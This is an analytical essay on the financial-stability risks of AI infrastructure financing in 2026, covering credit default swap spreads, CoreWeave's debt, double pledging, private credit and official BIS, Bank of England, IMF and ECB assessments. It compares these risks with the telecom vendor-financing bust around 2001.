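In March the BIS put hyperscalers' bond issuance for 2025 at more than $100 billion. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related issuance to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies. The industry as a whole, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. In December 2025 the Bank cited industry forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure could top $5 trillion, with around half coming from outside sources, mostly as debt, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

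The 8% is a share of one year's new bonds. Hyperscalers borrowed much less in earlier years, so their share of all outstanding bonds is probably smaller. The 8% is also a poor measure of default risk, because Alphabet, for example, could repay its bonds from advertising revenue even if its AI investments did badly.

The contractors that design and build data centres have no such cushion, and the BIS describes their balance sheets as comparatively weak. A contractor with $5 billion of annual revenue might spend 86% of it on materials and labour and a fixed $400 million on offices, equipment and permanent staff, leaving $300 million to pay $150 million of interest. If hyperscalers cancelled 30% of its work, revenue would fall to $3.5 billion and only $90 million would be left, so the contractor could no longer pay its interest even though it had kept 70% of its work.

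The BIS gives no example of a contractor in this position. The argument is sound, but it depends on a large cut in spending.

### What default insurance shows

A credit default swap is a form of insurance against a borrower failing to pay. The buyer pays an annual premium, called the spread and quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In mid-October the spread on Oracle's five-year swaps reached 288 basis points, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026), so insuring $100 of Oracle's debt cost $2.88 a year. If Oracle defaulted and that debt was then worth $40, the seller would pay the buyer the other $60.

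The spread can be turned into a rough probability of default. If s is the annual spread and R is the fraction of the debt that lenders recover, the seller breaks even when the yearly rate of default is about s / (1 − R). Over five years, the probability of default is then

P = 1 − e^(−5s / (1 − R))

Li reports that the spread for CoreWeave briefly reached 1,534 basis points (15.34 percentage points) on 25 November. With the usual assumption that lenders recover 40%, the formula gives a 72% chance of default within five years. Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, gives a spread of 1,314 basis points for the same day. Li and Prior may have used different data providers or times of day, but both figures are extremely high.

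These probabilities are almost certainly too high as forecasts, and the ranking of companies is more informative. Besides expected defaults, the spread includes the profit that sellers of insurance want for taking a risk, and they want more when investors are frightened. The BIS noted in March that spreads had also risen because hyperscalers were selling so many bonds.

| Company | Mid-October 2026, basis points | Latest reading, late November | Five-year default probability implied by the latest reading |
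|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Above 1,000 | 1,534 at its highest | 72% |
| SoftBank | 424 | No later figure | 30%, from October's spread |
| Oracle | 288 | 356 | 26% |
| Nvidia | A record, but well below Oracle | 143, then a new record | 11% |

Oracle's spread rose from below 40 basis points at the end of July 2025 to about 120 by the time of the Bank of England's report that December, according to The Edge Singapore. It roughly tripled again in the following year. Most of the large movement in credit markets came after the BIS's June warning, which said that the spreads of some AI firms had "begun to widen somewhat". The BIS's graph compared AI firms rated BBB or better with similar companies elsewhere, and the change since January 2025 fit on a scale of 20 basis points either side of zero.

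Circular financing does not explain the ranking very well. Nvidia is at the centre of the circular deals but has the lowest spread in the table, while Oracle has a much higher spread and no reported stake in OpenAI. CoreWeave, SoftBank and Oracle all have a lot of debt relative to their earnings and depend heavily on AI, particularly OpenAI. Lenders seem to care most about whether a company can survive if a customer falls short of expectations, whether or not the company owns shares in that customer.

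Nick Ferres, chief investment officer of the Singapore firm Vantage Point, said credit markets had been pricing in the risks of hyperscalers' circular financing and off-balance-sheet promises, Li reports. His interpretation combines circular deals with leases and guarantees, which worry lenders regardless of circular deals. Robert Cohen of the bond investor DoubleLine thought that prices already reflected the dangers and that the bonds were worth buying.

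Credit investors were less enthusiastic about Nvidia than shareholders were. Huang's return sent the shares up by more than 30%, but the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt did not fall back, and it reached a record high within two days. S&P Global Ratings put Nvidia's AA credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade that week, but its stated concern was how the board had handled Huang's departure and return.

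### CoreWeave as a test case

CoreWeave is the closest thing so far to a failure in the middle of the chain. It makes a loss and owes nearly $50 billion, and in October investors were selling its bonds due in 2032 for 77 cents on the dollar, Reuters reported. Its shares lost a quarter of their value in a week.

CoreWeave's management replied that a $104 billion revenue backlog could cover the company's debt commitments, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because the revenue must also cover electricity and staff, and some of it depends on capacity CoreWeave has not yet built. If OpenAI had not yet used any of its commitment of about $22.4 billion, that commitment would make up around a fifth of the backlog.

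CoreWeave can still borrow, but lenders want a rich customer to back each data centre. In late November, banks were preparing a multibillion-dollar loan at about 7%, far less than CoreWeave's bondholders were demanding, because the loan had Meta's backing, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*.

CoreWeave raises most of its money through loans tied to particular customer contracts. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investor's reading of seven loan agreements, finds that the cash from each contract first repays that contract's loan. Only the remainder reaches the parent company, which owes the ordinary bonds.

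This arrangement protects some lenders at the expense of others. If a contract brings in $1 billion a year after running costs and loan payments take $700 million, the parent gets $300 million. If the contract brings in 25% less, the loan payments stay the same and the parent gets $50 million, or 83% less. The bank that made the loan may lose nothing, while the parent's bondholders have good reason to worry. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that between 43% and 62% of the principal due in 2027 falls outside the contract loans.

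In November CoreWeave's executives said they did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, said, "Nor do we need to." They expected the company to rely mainly on contract loans, vendor financing (credit from suppliers), cash flow and advance payments from customers, including about $9 billion over the following three months.

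The plan may well work, but it ties CoreWeave even more closely to its customers and suppliers. A lab or hyperscaler that is short of cash will be slow to pay for computing power years in advance, so these payments could stop without any lab defaulting. If that happened while issuing bonds was still too expensive, CoreWeave would have to build less and buy fewer chips from Nvidia, which owns part of the company.

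### Pledging the same asset twice

If AI companies often pledged the same asset to more than one lender, as the BIS warns they might, some loans that look safe would be nearly worthless.

Suppose a neocloud owns chips worth $100 million and borrows $70 million against them. The lender thinks it has a cushion of $30 million. The neocloud then borrows another $70 million against the same chips from a second lender, which thinks it has the same cushion. Later the neocloud fails, and the chips sell for $60 million.

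With one loan, the lender would have lost $10 million. With two loans against the same chips, the lenders are owed $140 million but the chips sold for only $60 million, so they lose a total of $80 million. In the United States, a secured lender normally files a public notice of its claim, and the first to file usually gets paid first, so that lender would lose $10 million and the other would lose its entire $70 million.

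The register also makes it harder to pledge the same chips to two lenders, since a careful second lender can search it before paying out. The danger is greater when a borrower spreads its assets across several special purpose vehicles, or describes the chips so vaguely that the lenders cannot tell they have the same collateral. Opaque financing makes this kind of fraud easier, and it can also let a borrower pledge the same chips twice by mistake.

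In December 2025 the US Justice Department charged former executives of Tricolor, a car lender that had collapsed that September, with a fraud that included double pledging, or pledging the same loans to more than one lender. The case shows that professional lenders can miss double pledging for years, but it is not evidence about AI, and no example from AI supports the BIS's warning.

The first proven case of an AI borrower pledging the same chips to more than one lender could do damage beyond the losses on those loans. Other lenders would wonder whether someone else also had a claim on the chips securing their loans, and might stop lending until they had checked.

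### From AI companies to other borrowers

An AI bust would become a financial crisis only if lenders cut lending to companies that have little to do with AI. The BIS argues that falling share prices can cause this. A company's net worth, the value of its assets minus its debts, protects lenders against loss.

For example, a company with $10 billion in assets and $6 billion in debt can lose 40% of its assets' value before lenders are in danger. If investors decide the assets are worth only $7 billion, a further fall of about 14% would wipe out the company's net worth. Lenders will then want a higher interest rate, even if the company has never missed a payment.

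In the BIS's monthly data from January 1997 to May 2026, the link between falling shares and wider credit spreads is strongest for high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue. A recession or a pandemic damages both shares and bonds, so the link does not prove that falling shares caused the wider spreads.

This link was weak in the autumn. Li reports that on 25 November the spread on the CDX investment-grade index, which tracks the cost of insuring the debt of a broad group of American companies, reached its highest level since 31 March. That was still no higher than at the end of March, when the Iran war had frightened markets. Technology companies in the index may also have caused some of the rise. The Bank of England likewise found limited spillovers across markets, although EconoTimes reports that the Bank saw wider spreads among lower-rated borrowers linked to AI.

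The Bank found that hedge funds amplified the fall in share prices somewhat by selling shares they had bought with borrowed money. It thinks that in a more severe shock, large investors might also sell government bonds to cover their losses, Morningstar reports. Such bond sales, which AI has not caused so far, would raise borrowing costs for governments and for everyone whose mortgage rate follows government bonds.

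### Private credit, banks and insurers

Direct lending funds, which raise money from investors and lend it to companies, are the largest part of private credit. Over five years they have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology sectors, which now make up about 15% of their portfolios, according to the BIS. These loans are larger than the funds' other loans but have similar interest rates and lengths, so the BIS wonders whether lenders are charging enough for the risk.

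The 15% includes lending to ordinary software companies as well as to data centres. Some of those software companies would suffer if AI succeeded, because their customers could use AI instead, so an AI bust might even help them. The BIS does not give separate shares for borrowers that depend on AI's success and borrowers threatened by it.

Based on a rough calculation, direct losses would probably be manageable. A hypothetical fund has $10 billion of loans, including $1.5 billion to AI and IT companies. If half of the AI and IT loans fail and the fund recovers 40% on them, it loses $450 million. If the fund had raised $6 billion from investors and borrowed the other $4 billion from banks, its investors would lose 7.5% of their money and the banks would lose nothing.

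The funds' investors could still cause trouble by asking for their money back. A fund that has to return $1 billion must sell loans or stop making new ones, so a small manufacturer that has never bought an AI chip may be unable to renew its loan. The BIS reported in June that funds for ordinary savers were already receiving more withdrawal requests. Some sold assets to repay investors even though their contracts did not require it.

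This weakness has been observed, but the autumn fall in AI shares cannot have caused the withdrawals, which came before it. The BIS does not attribute them to AI either. Several funds often lend to the same software company, so that company's failure could alarm investors in all of them.

The link to AI became more direct in October, when CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) relays a Reuters report that called the drop one of the clearest market tests yet of private credit's role in AI infrastructure.

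Insurers and private credit funds are also lending to the separate companies that build data centres for hyperscalers. Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov of the BIS warned in March that these structures tie hyperscalers more closely to non-bank lenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). An insurer with such a loan depends on a hyperscaler's rent for many years, but some leases have exit clauses that could end the rent early.

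Banks lend to private credit funds and are also tied to them through insurers, links the BIS calls "growing and opaque". In the example above, the bank was safe because the fund's investors would absorb the first $6 billion of losses. It would be less safe if it had also lent to CoreWeave, to a contractor and to an insurer that owned data-centre debt, since all of them could get into trouble together. Regulators would need to see all of those loans to know how exposed the bank was, and they often cannot.

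### Households with shares

Shareholders who feel poorer tend to spend less, which economists call a wealth effect. The BIS expects this effect to be stronger than in the past, because American households' holdings of shares and mutual funds have more than doubled relative to their income since 2010.

The effect would spread beyond the United States. US companies make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, which many investment funds track. If American shares fell by 20% and all others stayed level, a saver in Germany or Japan with money in one of these funds would lose 12.8%, before any change in exchange rates.

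The size of the effect depends on how much people cut back and how long prices stay low. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week to 20 November. If households had borne the whole loss and cut their annual spending by three cents for every dollar of it, they would have spent about $120 billion less, which is well under 1% of what American consumers spend in a year. The true effect was probably smaller, because foreigners and institutions bore some of the loss and prices partly recovered within days.

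On the same assumption, however, a lasting loss of $20 trillion would reduce spending by $600 billion, or nearly 3%, which could be enough to cause a recession. This may be the most dangerous link because high share prices are enough to create the risk, even without defaults, hidden loans or circular deals.

### Why the losses might stay contained

The BIS took a calmer view in January 2026. Its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate", although it noted that AI companies would have to meet high earnings expectations.

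Much of the money at risk came from shareholders, who, unlike unpaid lenders, cannot force a failing company to sell its assets cheaply. Nvidia's shareholders lost more than $2.5 trillion in six weeks while the company reported excellent results, but a loss of that size on bank loans would have been catastrophic.

The hyperscalers are also rich, and most of the bonds they issued in 2025 run for more than five years, according to the BIS. A company that has already borrowed at 5% until 2033 doesn't pay more on that debt when its credit spread rises. It pays more only on new borrowing, which it can reduce by building less.

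This protects the hyperscalers' lenders well, but a hyperscaler stays safe in a slump by cancelling data centres, and those cancellations would ruin the contractors and neoclouds. The losses would then fall on weaker companies with smaller debts, which is better for the financial system than a failure at Microsoft but still bad for those companies' lenders.

Banks are in better condition than they were before 2008. Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears* reports that the Bank of England's 2025 stress test found British banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions became much worse than expected. The result does not cover American banks, which are closer to the AI boom, or the funds and insurers that have done much of the newer lending.

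A bust could even bring some relief to other borrowers. The Bank of England thinks AI companies are raising so much money that they may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If they stopped, more savings would be available for everyone else, and central banks could cut rates if inflation from the energy crisis had eased. But extra savings and lower rates wouldn't help much if lenders had become too frightened to lend.

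Events in the autumn partly support the view that a collapse would be contained. Most companies outside AI could still borrow at reasonable rates even as Nvidia lost almost half its value. But Nvidia was still reporting more demand for chips than it could easily meet, so the contractors and neoclouds further down the chain had not yet faced a cut in spending.

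## The historical record: suppliers that financed their customers

AI spending has not yet fallen sharply, so the best evidence of what would happen if it did comes from earlier booms. Of the four booms that the BIS compares with AI, the dotcom boom of the late 1990s is the closest precedent for circular financing, because telecom equipment makers lent their customers billions of dollars to buy equipment.

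### What the BIS graph measures

The BIS plots investment in each boom as a multiple of its level just before the boom, but the type of investment varies. The canal line covers American spending on canal construction from 1835, and the railway line covers all investment in Great Britain from 1843. The 1920s line covers all American private fixed investment from 1921, and the dotcom line covers American investment in information-processing equipment and software from 1995. The AI line covers only hyperscalers' capital expenditure since 2023.

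This makes the heights of the lines hard to compare. Suppose railways made up a fifth of British investment, and railway investment quadrupled while all other investment stayed level. Total investment would rise to only 1.6 times its starting level. A line that tracks a few companies at the centre of a boom will therefore tend to rise much faster than one that tracks a whole economy.

The BIS's four examples all ended in recession, so they can't show how often booms end that way. The BIS leaves out cloud computing, where investment grew through the 2010s without a comparable bust. The recessions also had other causes. A bad harvest and expensive grain imports contributed to the British crisis of 1847, and bank failures caused much of the damage after 1929. The graph's title calls boom and bust a "regular feature" of major innovations, but Hernández de Cos said more cautiously that such cycles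 "often accompany" breakthroughs.

The comparison supports the modest conclusion that a useful technology can still lose its early investors a lot of money. But the BIS does not show who paid for the investment, so the graph is not evidence that circular financing made any of these busts worse. The accounts of the telecom equipment makers are much more useful for judging that.

### Lending to win orders

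The telecom boom began in 1997. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, attributes it to changes in technology and regulation, and stresses how inaccurate market forecasts proved. New phone and internet companies needed expensive networks before they had many customers. Equipment makers competed for their orders partly by lending them the money, a practice known as vendor financing.

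Lucent, the former equipment arm of AT&T, was the most aggressive lender, according to the news site Tech Monitor. Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* puts its customer financing commitments at $8.1 billion in September 2000, including loans that customers had not yet drawn. Lucent had made large commitments as a condition of winning or bidding for contracts, so its support was tied to sales as explicitly as Nvidia's is in Ohio.

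Martina Hund-Mejean, Lucent's new treasurer, found that the sales staff had pushed the finance department aside. Treasury & Risk (2002) reports that the sales staff had disregarded warnings about customers' creditworthiness to keep revenue growing at the double-digit rates investors liked. Lucent used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2000.

Nortel, its Canadian rival, had $5.2 billion of commitments at the end of 2000, according to Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2001. Cisco, which sold routers and switches, was more careful. It offered $1.1 billion in 2001, mostly as leases, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

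| | Lucent | Nortel | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer financing | $8.1 billion committed, September 2000 | $5.2 billion committed, December 2000 | $1.1 billion offered, 2001 |
| Share of a year's sales | 28% | 18% | 5% |
| Cost of bad credit | $2.6 billion of charges on customer financing over two years | Provisions against customer loans rose from $433 million to $887 million in 2001 | $268 million provision for doubtful accounts in the year to July 2001 |
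| Change in total sales | Down 57% in two years | Down 37% in 2001 | Up 18% in the year to July 2001 |

### Winstar

Lucent's best-known bad loan was to Winstar, a broadband company that it had given a $2 billion line of credit in October 1998, according to the magazine *CFO*. *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (Gregson, 2001) reports that Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments in April 2001, filed for bankruptcy, and sued Lucent for $10 billion over their supply agreement. Three borrowers, including Winstar and the Australian phone company One.Tel, accounted for about 60% of the $2.2 billion that Lucent set aside for bad debts that year.

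A court later ruled that Lucent had enough influence over Winstar to count as an insider. Under American bankruptcy law, insiders may have to return payments they received up to a year before a company fails, compared with three months for other creditors. The ruling cost Lucent about $300 million. A chip maker that owned part of a failed AI lab and influenced the lab's purchases might face the same argument.

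The court also found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it. This finding is much stronger evidence of inflated demand than anything now public about AI.

The SEC separately accused Lucent of a $1.1 billion accounting fraud that included hidden side agreements with customers and an improperly recorded $125 million software sale to Winstar. Lucent settled the case. The lending was legal, and the disputed revenue was less than 4% of Lucent's sales for the year.

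### Where the losses came from

Bad loans to customers caused only about a tenth of Lucent's losses. Over two years, it lost $26 billion on its continuing operations, including $2.6 billion in charges for customer financing. The collapse in orders was far more damaging. Lucent attributed it mainly to phone companies spending less, and said that customers' worsening credit reduced sales to a much lesser degree in its main division, which sold equipment for fixed-line networks. That division's five largest customers accounted for 40% to 45% of its lost sales in each year, and large phone companies generally had less need of Lucent's loans.

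If AI followed the same pattern, Nvidia would lose much more from hyperscalers cutting their orders than from the labs and neoclouds it has supported.

The loans worsened Lucent's cash shortage. Lucent had hoped to sell many of them to banks and other investors, who stopped buying as the customers weakened. Nortel had the same problem, which it blamed partly on falling credit ratings, both its customers' and its own. Both companies had to keep more of the loans just as their sales were falling. Vendor financing was therefore an amplifier in the BIS's sense, although the fall in telecom spending caused most of the harm.

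A supplier could sell a customer loan and still carry its risk. In September 2000 Lucent helped set up a trust to buy some of its customer loans. Two years later the trust held about $350 million of loans to five borrowers, all in default. Lucent's insurance subsidiary had taken on the risk of those loans, then passed losses above the first $90 million to an outside insurer, which ended up owing $298 million. Few outsiders would have guessed how much that insurer stood to lose on struggling phone companies.

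Suppliers' total credit commitments overstated their risk, because a supplier could often withdraw undrawn credit when a customer missed its targets. Nortel's chief executive, John Roth, said its credit commitments had fallen from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion in the first three months of 2001, according to eWeek. Money already lent was much harder to recover. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel Communications, and after NETtel filed for bankruptcy, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million.

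### Cisco's shares and stockpiles

Cisco also lent to companies that failed, including $180 million to ICG Communications, but it could easily absorb the losses. In July 2001 Cisco had $18.5 billion of cash and investments, and its operations had brought in $6.4 billion over the previous year.

Cisco's larger losses came from inventory and purchase commitments. Parts had been scarce during the boom, so it had built up stocks and promised to buy more. When demand suddenly fell, it took a charge of $2.25 billion for equipment and parts it no longer expected to use. The BIS worries about similar stockpiling and purchase commitments in AI.

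The unrealised gains on Cisco's shares in listed companies also shrank by $5.8 billion in a year, more than 20 times its provision for doubtful accounts. These were investments of all kinds, and much of the fall reversed earlier paper gains. Still, Cisco was a rich supplier that held shares, so it is a better guide than Lucent to what might happen to Nvidia's stakes. Cisco reported a $1 billion loss for the year and stayed in business.

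### Swapping capacity

Global Crossing and Qwest owned long-distance fibre networks and sold other carriers long-term rights to use part of them. They also swapped capacity with other carriers and with each other. These swaps are closer to the popular idea of round-tripping than Lucent's loans are, because the two companies in a swap sold each other much the same thing.

If two carriers each pay the other $100 million for 20 years of capacity, neither ends up with more cash. But if each records its sale at once and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, it reports $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of that cost in the first year.

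The companies argued that they needed routes they did not own, and that a swap was cheaper than laying another cable. Members of Congress who investigated the deals in 2002 suspected that the carriers had bought unneeded capacity to meet revenue targets. Either explanation could be true of a particular swap, and the contract would look the same. Qwest restated its accounts and in 2004 agreed to pay $250 million to settle SEC charges of a much wider accounting fraud, without admitting or denying the charges. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and later settled a narrower case about its disclosure of the swaps.

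One way to judge a swap is by whether the buyer used the capacity. AI deals do better on that test because the labs run their services on the chips they receive. The deals would look more like swaps if labs kept buying computing power while leaving large amounts of it idle.

### Why 2001 was not 2008

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in a 2002 speech that telecom companies worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001. Hundreds of them failed, according to PBS's *Boom and Bust*. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman during the 2008 crisis, later said that the fall in dotcom shares had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth. Yet the American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, and no banking crisis followed. The recession that began in December 2007 lasted 18 months, and unemployment reached 10%.

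The difference had much more to do with who bore the losses than with their size. Shareholders bore most of the dotcom losses, and few had borrowed much to buy their shares. The telecom companies were deep in debt, but most of their lenders had not borrowed heavily themselves. Bond funds, pension funds and insurers held a lot of the telecom debt, and banks had spread their part of it widely.

In 2008 the lenders themselves were deep in debt. Bear Stearns, an investment bank with large mortgage holdings, had $11.8 billion of shareholders' money and $383.6 billion of liabilities at the end of 2007, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out the shareholders' money. The bank also borrowed as much as $70 billion overnight, and its lenders could refuse to renew those loans the next morning.

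Suppose a bond fund with no debt owns $100 million of telecom bonds and loses half its money. Its investors are $50 million poorer, but the fund has no lenders to repay. Now suppose a bank buys $100 million of mortgage securities with $3 million of its own money and $97 million of overnight loans. A loss of only $5 million leaves it owing $2 million more than it owns. Each lender will want its money back before the others ask for theirs, and the bank has to sell its securities quickly, which lowers their price for every other bank that holds them.

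The Federal Reserve also helped the economy in 2001 by cutting its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year, and rising house prices supported spending. Inflation and public debt could leave less room for such a response to an AI bust.

### Applying the tests to AI

On these tests, AI financing in late 2026 looks much more like telecom financing than mortgage lending. Shareholders would bear a large part of the losses, and most of the hyperscalers' recent bonds do not fall due for years. Neoclouds and contractors have borrowed heavily, but so had the telecom start-ups. The risk of a banking crisis depends more on how much their lenders have borrowed, and from whom.

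The evidence is also weakest here, because private credit funds and insurers have done much of the newer lending and outsiders can see little of it. Spreading risk works well only if the people who end up with it can afford the losses. Greenspan argued in 2002 that credit derivatives had helped protect banks by spreading telecom losses. Six years later, AIG needed a government rescue after using similar contracts to insure mortgage securities.

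Even without a banking crisis, a bust could do more harm than the one in 2001, because shares made up a larger part of American households' wealth at the end of 2025 than at the end of 1998, according to the BIS.

### Nvidia beside Lucent

Nvidia has promised more support than Lucent did relative to sales, but much less relative to profits. Its guarantees, its promises to rent computing power and the investments it had promised in July come to roughly $179 billion. That is about 47% of its annual sales at the July quarter's rate, compared with 28% at Lucent. But Nvidia could earn that much in a little over eight months at its latest rate of profit. The $8.1 billion Lucent promised was more than five and a half times its profit in the 2000 financial year, and Lucent's operations were already using more cash than they brought in.

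But profits can disappear quickly. Lucent's gross margin fell from 40.5% to 9.7% in one year. If Nvidia's profits fell by 80%, its commitments would equal nearly three and a half years of profit. That would be uncomfortable, but the ratio would still be lower than Lucent's at the height of its boom.

Unlike Lucent, Nvidia prefers buying shares in its customers to lending to them. A lab owes its shareholders no interest, so a supplier's stake cannot push it into bankruptcy the way a missed interest payment to lenders could push Winstar. But Nvidia's largest promises are guarantees, which are closer to Lucent's lending.

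Other differences make AI financing more worrying. Nvidia's promises are about seven times as large as Lucent's and Nortel's combined, after adjusting for inflation. Telecom suppliers lent to many small companies, while their largest customers could mostly pay for their own purchases. OpenAI, by contrast, is one of the largest buyers of computing power and depends heavily on outside money.

Chips also lose their value much faster than unused fibre did, which is bad for lenders but could help chip makers recover. Nortel's sales of long-distance optical equipment fell by 71% in 2001 as phone companies made do with the networks they had. AI companies could not make do with old chips for nearly as long, so orders might return sooner, but probably too late for lenders that had relied on the old chips as collateral.

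## Official judgements: what other authorities found and what they propose

Official warnings about AI financing grew stronger during 2026, although most official calculations were fairly reassuring. The two conflict less than they seem to, because central banks have mostly calculated how a fall in AI shares or a shock to private credit would affect financial institutions, especially banks. None of these tests isolates circular financing, so the warnings about it rest largely on judgement.

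### January to June

In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* called the risks moderate. It gives the views of Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees, not those of the BIS. It mentions circular financing in part of one sentence and cites a news article as the source.

They were calm partly because the AI boom was relatively small. The rise in American AI investment, at around 1% of GDP, was half as large as the rise in IT investment during the dotcom boom, and less than a fifth as large as Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s or Australia's later mining boom. But the three economists pointed out that a small boom can still end badly. The sharpest slowdown in their sample followed the dotcom boom, which was also small relative to GDP.

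The comparison may also understate the AI boom. The economists assumed that spending on data-centre equipment was three times the cost of construction, rather than measuring it directly. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from a policy group at Vanderbilt University, puts the five hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure for 2026 at about $700 billion. That is a little over 2% of American GDP, which would bring AI much closer to the dotcom boom, although some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI.

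*Financing the AI boom* also found that private lenders charged AI companies almost the same margin as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. The economists thought this was hard to reconcile with the companies' very high share prices. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were expecting too much. But lenders and shareholders could both be right. If a company has an ordinary chance of failing and a small chance of enormous success, that small chance makes its shares more valuable but doesn't benefit its lenders, who only get their money back with interest.

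By June, hyperscalers were borrowing much more, the Iran war had made higher interest rates more likely, and savers were pulling money out of private credit funds. The BIS had also tallied circular commitments and modelled the investment race. These are good reasons for a stronger warning. The apparent jump in private credit's exposure is a weaker reason, because the January bulletin's figure of almost 8% of private credit loans covers only AI companies, while the June figure of 15% also includes the rest of the IT sector.

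The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and monitors the world economy, was also fairly calm. In its April *Global Financial Stability Report*, it mentioned circular financing but judged that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". It thought a long war could slow AI investment and reduce the value of companies that relied on circular deals. The IMF also ran a stylised scenario for hyperscalers' balance sheets, but it was about equipment becoming obsolete, not circular financing.

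The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* of May 2026 also put war first. In a separate test, the ECB simulated a severe shock to global private credit markets and found "limited" direct losses for eurozone institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds could lose more from the spillovers. A pension fund that holds no private loans may still own high-yield bonds and shares, whose prices could fall when private lenders become alarmed.

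The ECB's test covers one way an AI bust could spread, but not the circular deals. Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble* quotes the ECB's warning that AI profits "could disappoint", and attributes the complaint about circular deals to critics of the industry.

### The Bank of England's scenario

In July the Bank of England published the official test that most closely models an AI bust. Its staff assumed a shock that starts in the United States, as investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits. In this scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, corporate credit spreads rise by 350 basis points, and the dollar weakens persistently.

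In this scenario, British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. The fall in share prices causes roughly 0.8 points of that (about 36%), and wider credit spreads cause roughly 1.1 points (about half). A company that needs to borrow £100 million would pay £3.5 million more in interest each year, so some companies would cancel investments that have nothing to do with AI. This supports the BIS's argument that an AI bust would cause much of its harm by making credit more expensive for everyone.

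The Bank of England judged that British banks would withstand the shock, because they had already passed stress tests with worse economic assumptions. This judgement about the banks is fairly convincing, but it depends on the markets for British and American government bonds still working. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure.

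The scenario does not model circular financing separately. It assumes the 45% fall, so the test cannot show whether circular deals would turn a 30% fall into a 45% one. To find out, the staff would have to run the scenario with and without the suppliers' stakes and purchase commitments.

Elsewhere in the July report, the Bank of England warned that AI companies' revenue forecasts "may reflect" circular financing, which it said creates "self-reinforcing capital loops". The BIS had avoided this claim, which is close to the argument that circular deals inflate demand. The Bank supported it by describing in general terms how the deals work, but did not estimate how much revenue they create. It treated the deals as one of several reasons that forecasts could prove wrong, alongside electricity shortages and slow adoption by businesses.

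The Bank's reassurance about debt may not last. Hyperscalers accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade dollar debt in the United States at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of what companies had issued in 2026 by early May. If their share of new debt stays this high, the same shock would cause larger credit losses the later it came.

Later in July, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) warned in another BIS bulletin, *AI and the global economy*, that excessive optimism could lead to overinvestment and weaker credit quality. They did not mention circular financing, but this is only weak evidence that they thought it unimportant, since they were writing mainly about monetary policy and referred readers to the June report for more on a correction.

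Aldasoro and colleagues also describe how a bust could spread across borders. Five companies earned 43% of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. A sharp fall in chip orders could therefore hurt the whole Korean economy, even if Korean banks had lent nothing to American AI companies.

### The IMF counts the deals

By October, the IMF was much more worried. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) named an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks. It described circular financing as a way for trouble at a few companies to spread to their investors, so the IMF, like the BIS, treats the practice as an amplifier of financial trouble.

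Unlike the BIS, the IMF also published totals. It examined 14 circular deals since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The equity would cover about 21% of the promised purchases, far more than Microsoft's stake in OpenAI covers, but most of the money would still have to come from other sources.

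The $1.4 trillion in the headline of Stan (2026), *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, is what customers have promised to spend over several years, not a sum going round in a circle. It covers 14 deals, unlike Sam Altman's November 2025 figure for OpenAI's commitments alone, which was also $1.4 trillion. Stan reports that the companies receiving the investments owe only about $320 billion of the $650 billion in debt, so not all of it is borrowing by weak AI companies.

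The IMF describes the danger as "wrong-way risk", which means that an investor's losses tend to occur together. Suppose a supplier owns $3 billion of shares in a lab and expects to earn $4 billion of profit from the lab's orders. There is a 10% chance that the shares become worthless and a 10% chance that the orders disappear. The chance of losing the full $7 billion is 1% if these events are independent, but 10% if the lab's failure would cause both. The average loss is $700 million in either case.

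This is the clearest official explanation of why circular deals are riskier than their average losses suggest, but it does not show that the losses would bring down the supplier. In the example, they would barely affect a supplier that earns $60 billion a quarter, though a neocloud with the same exposure might fail.

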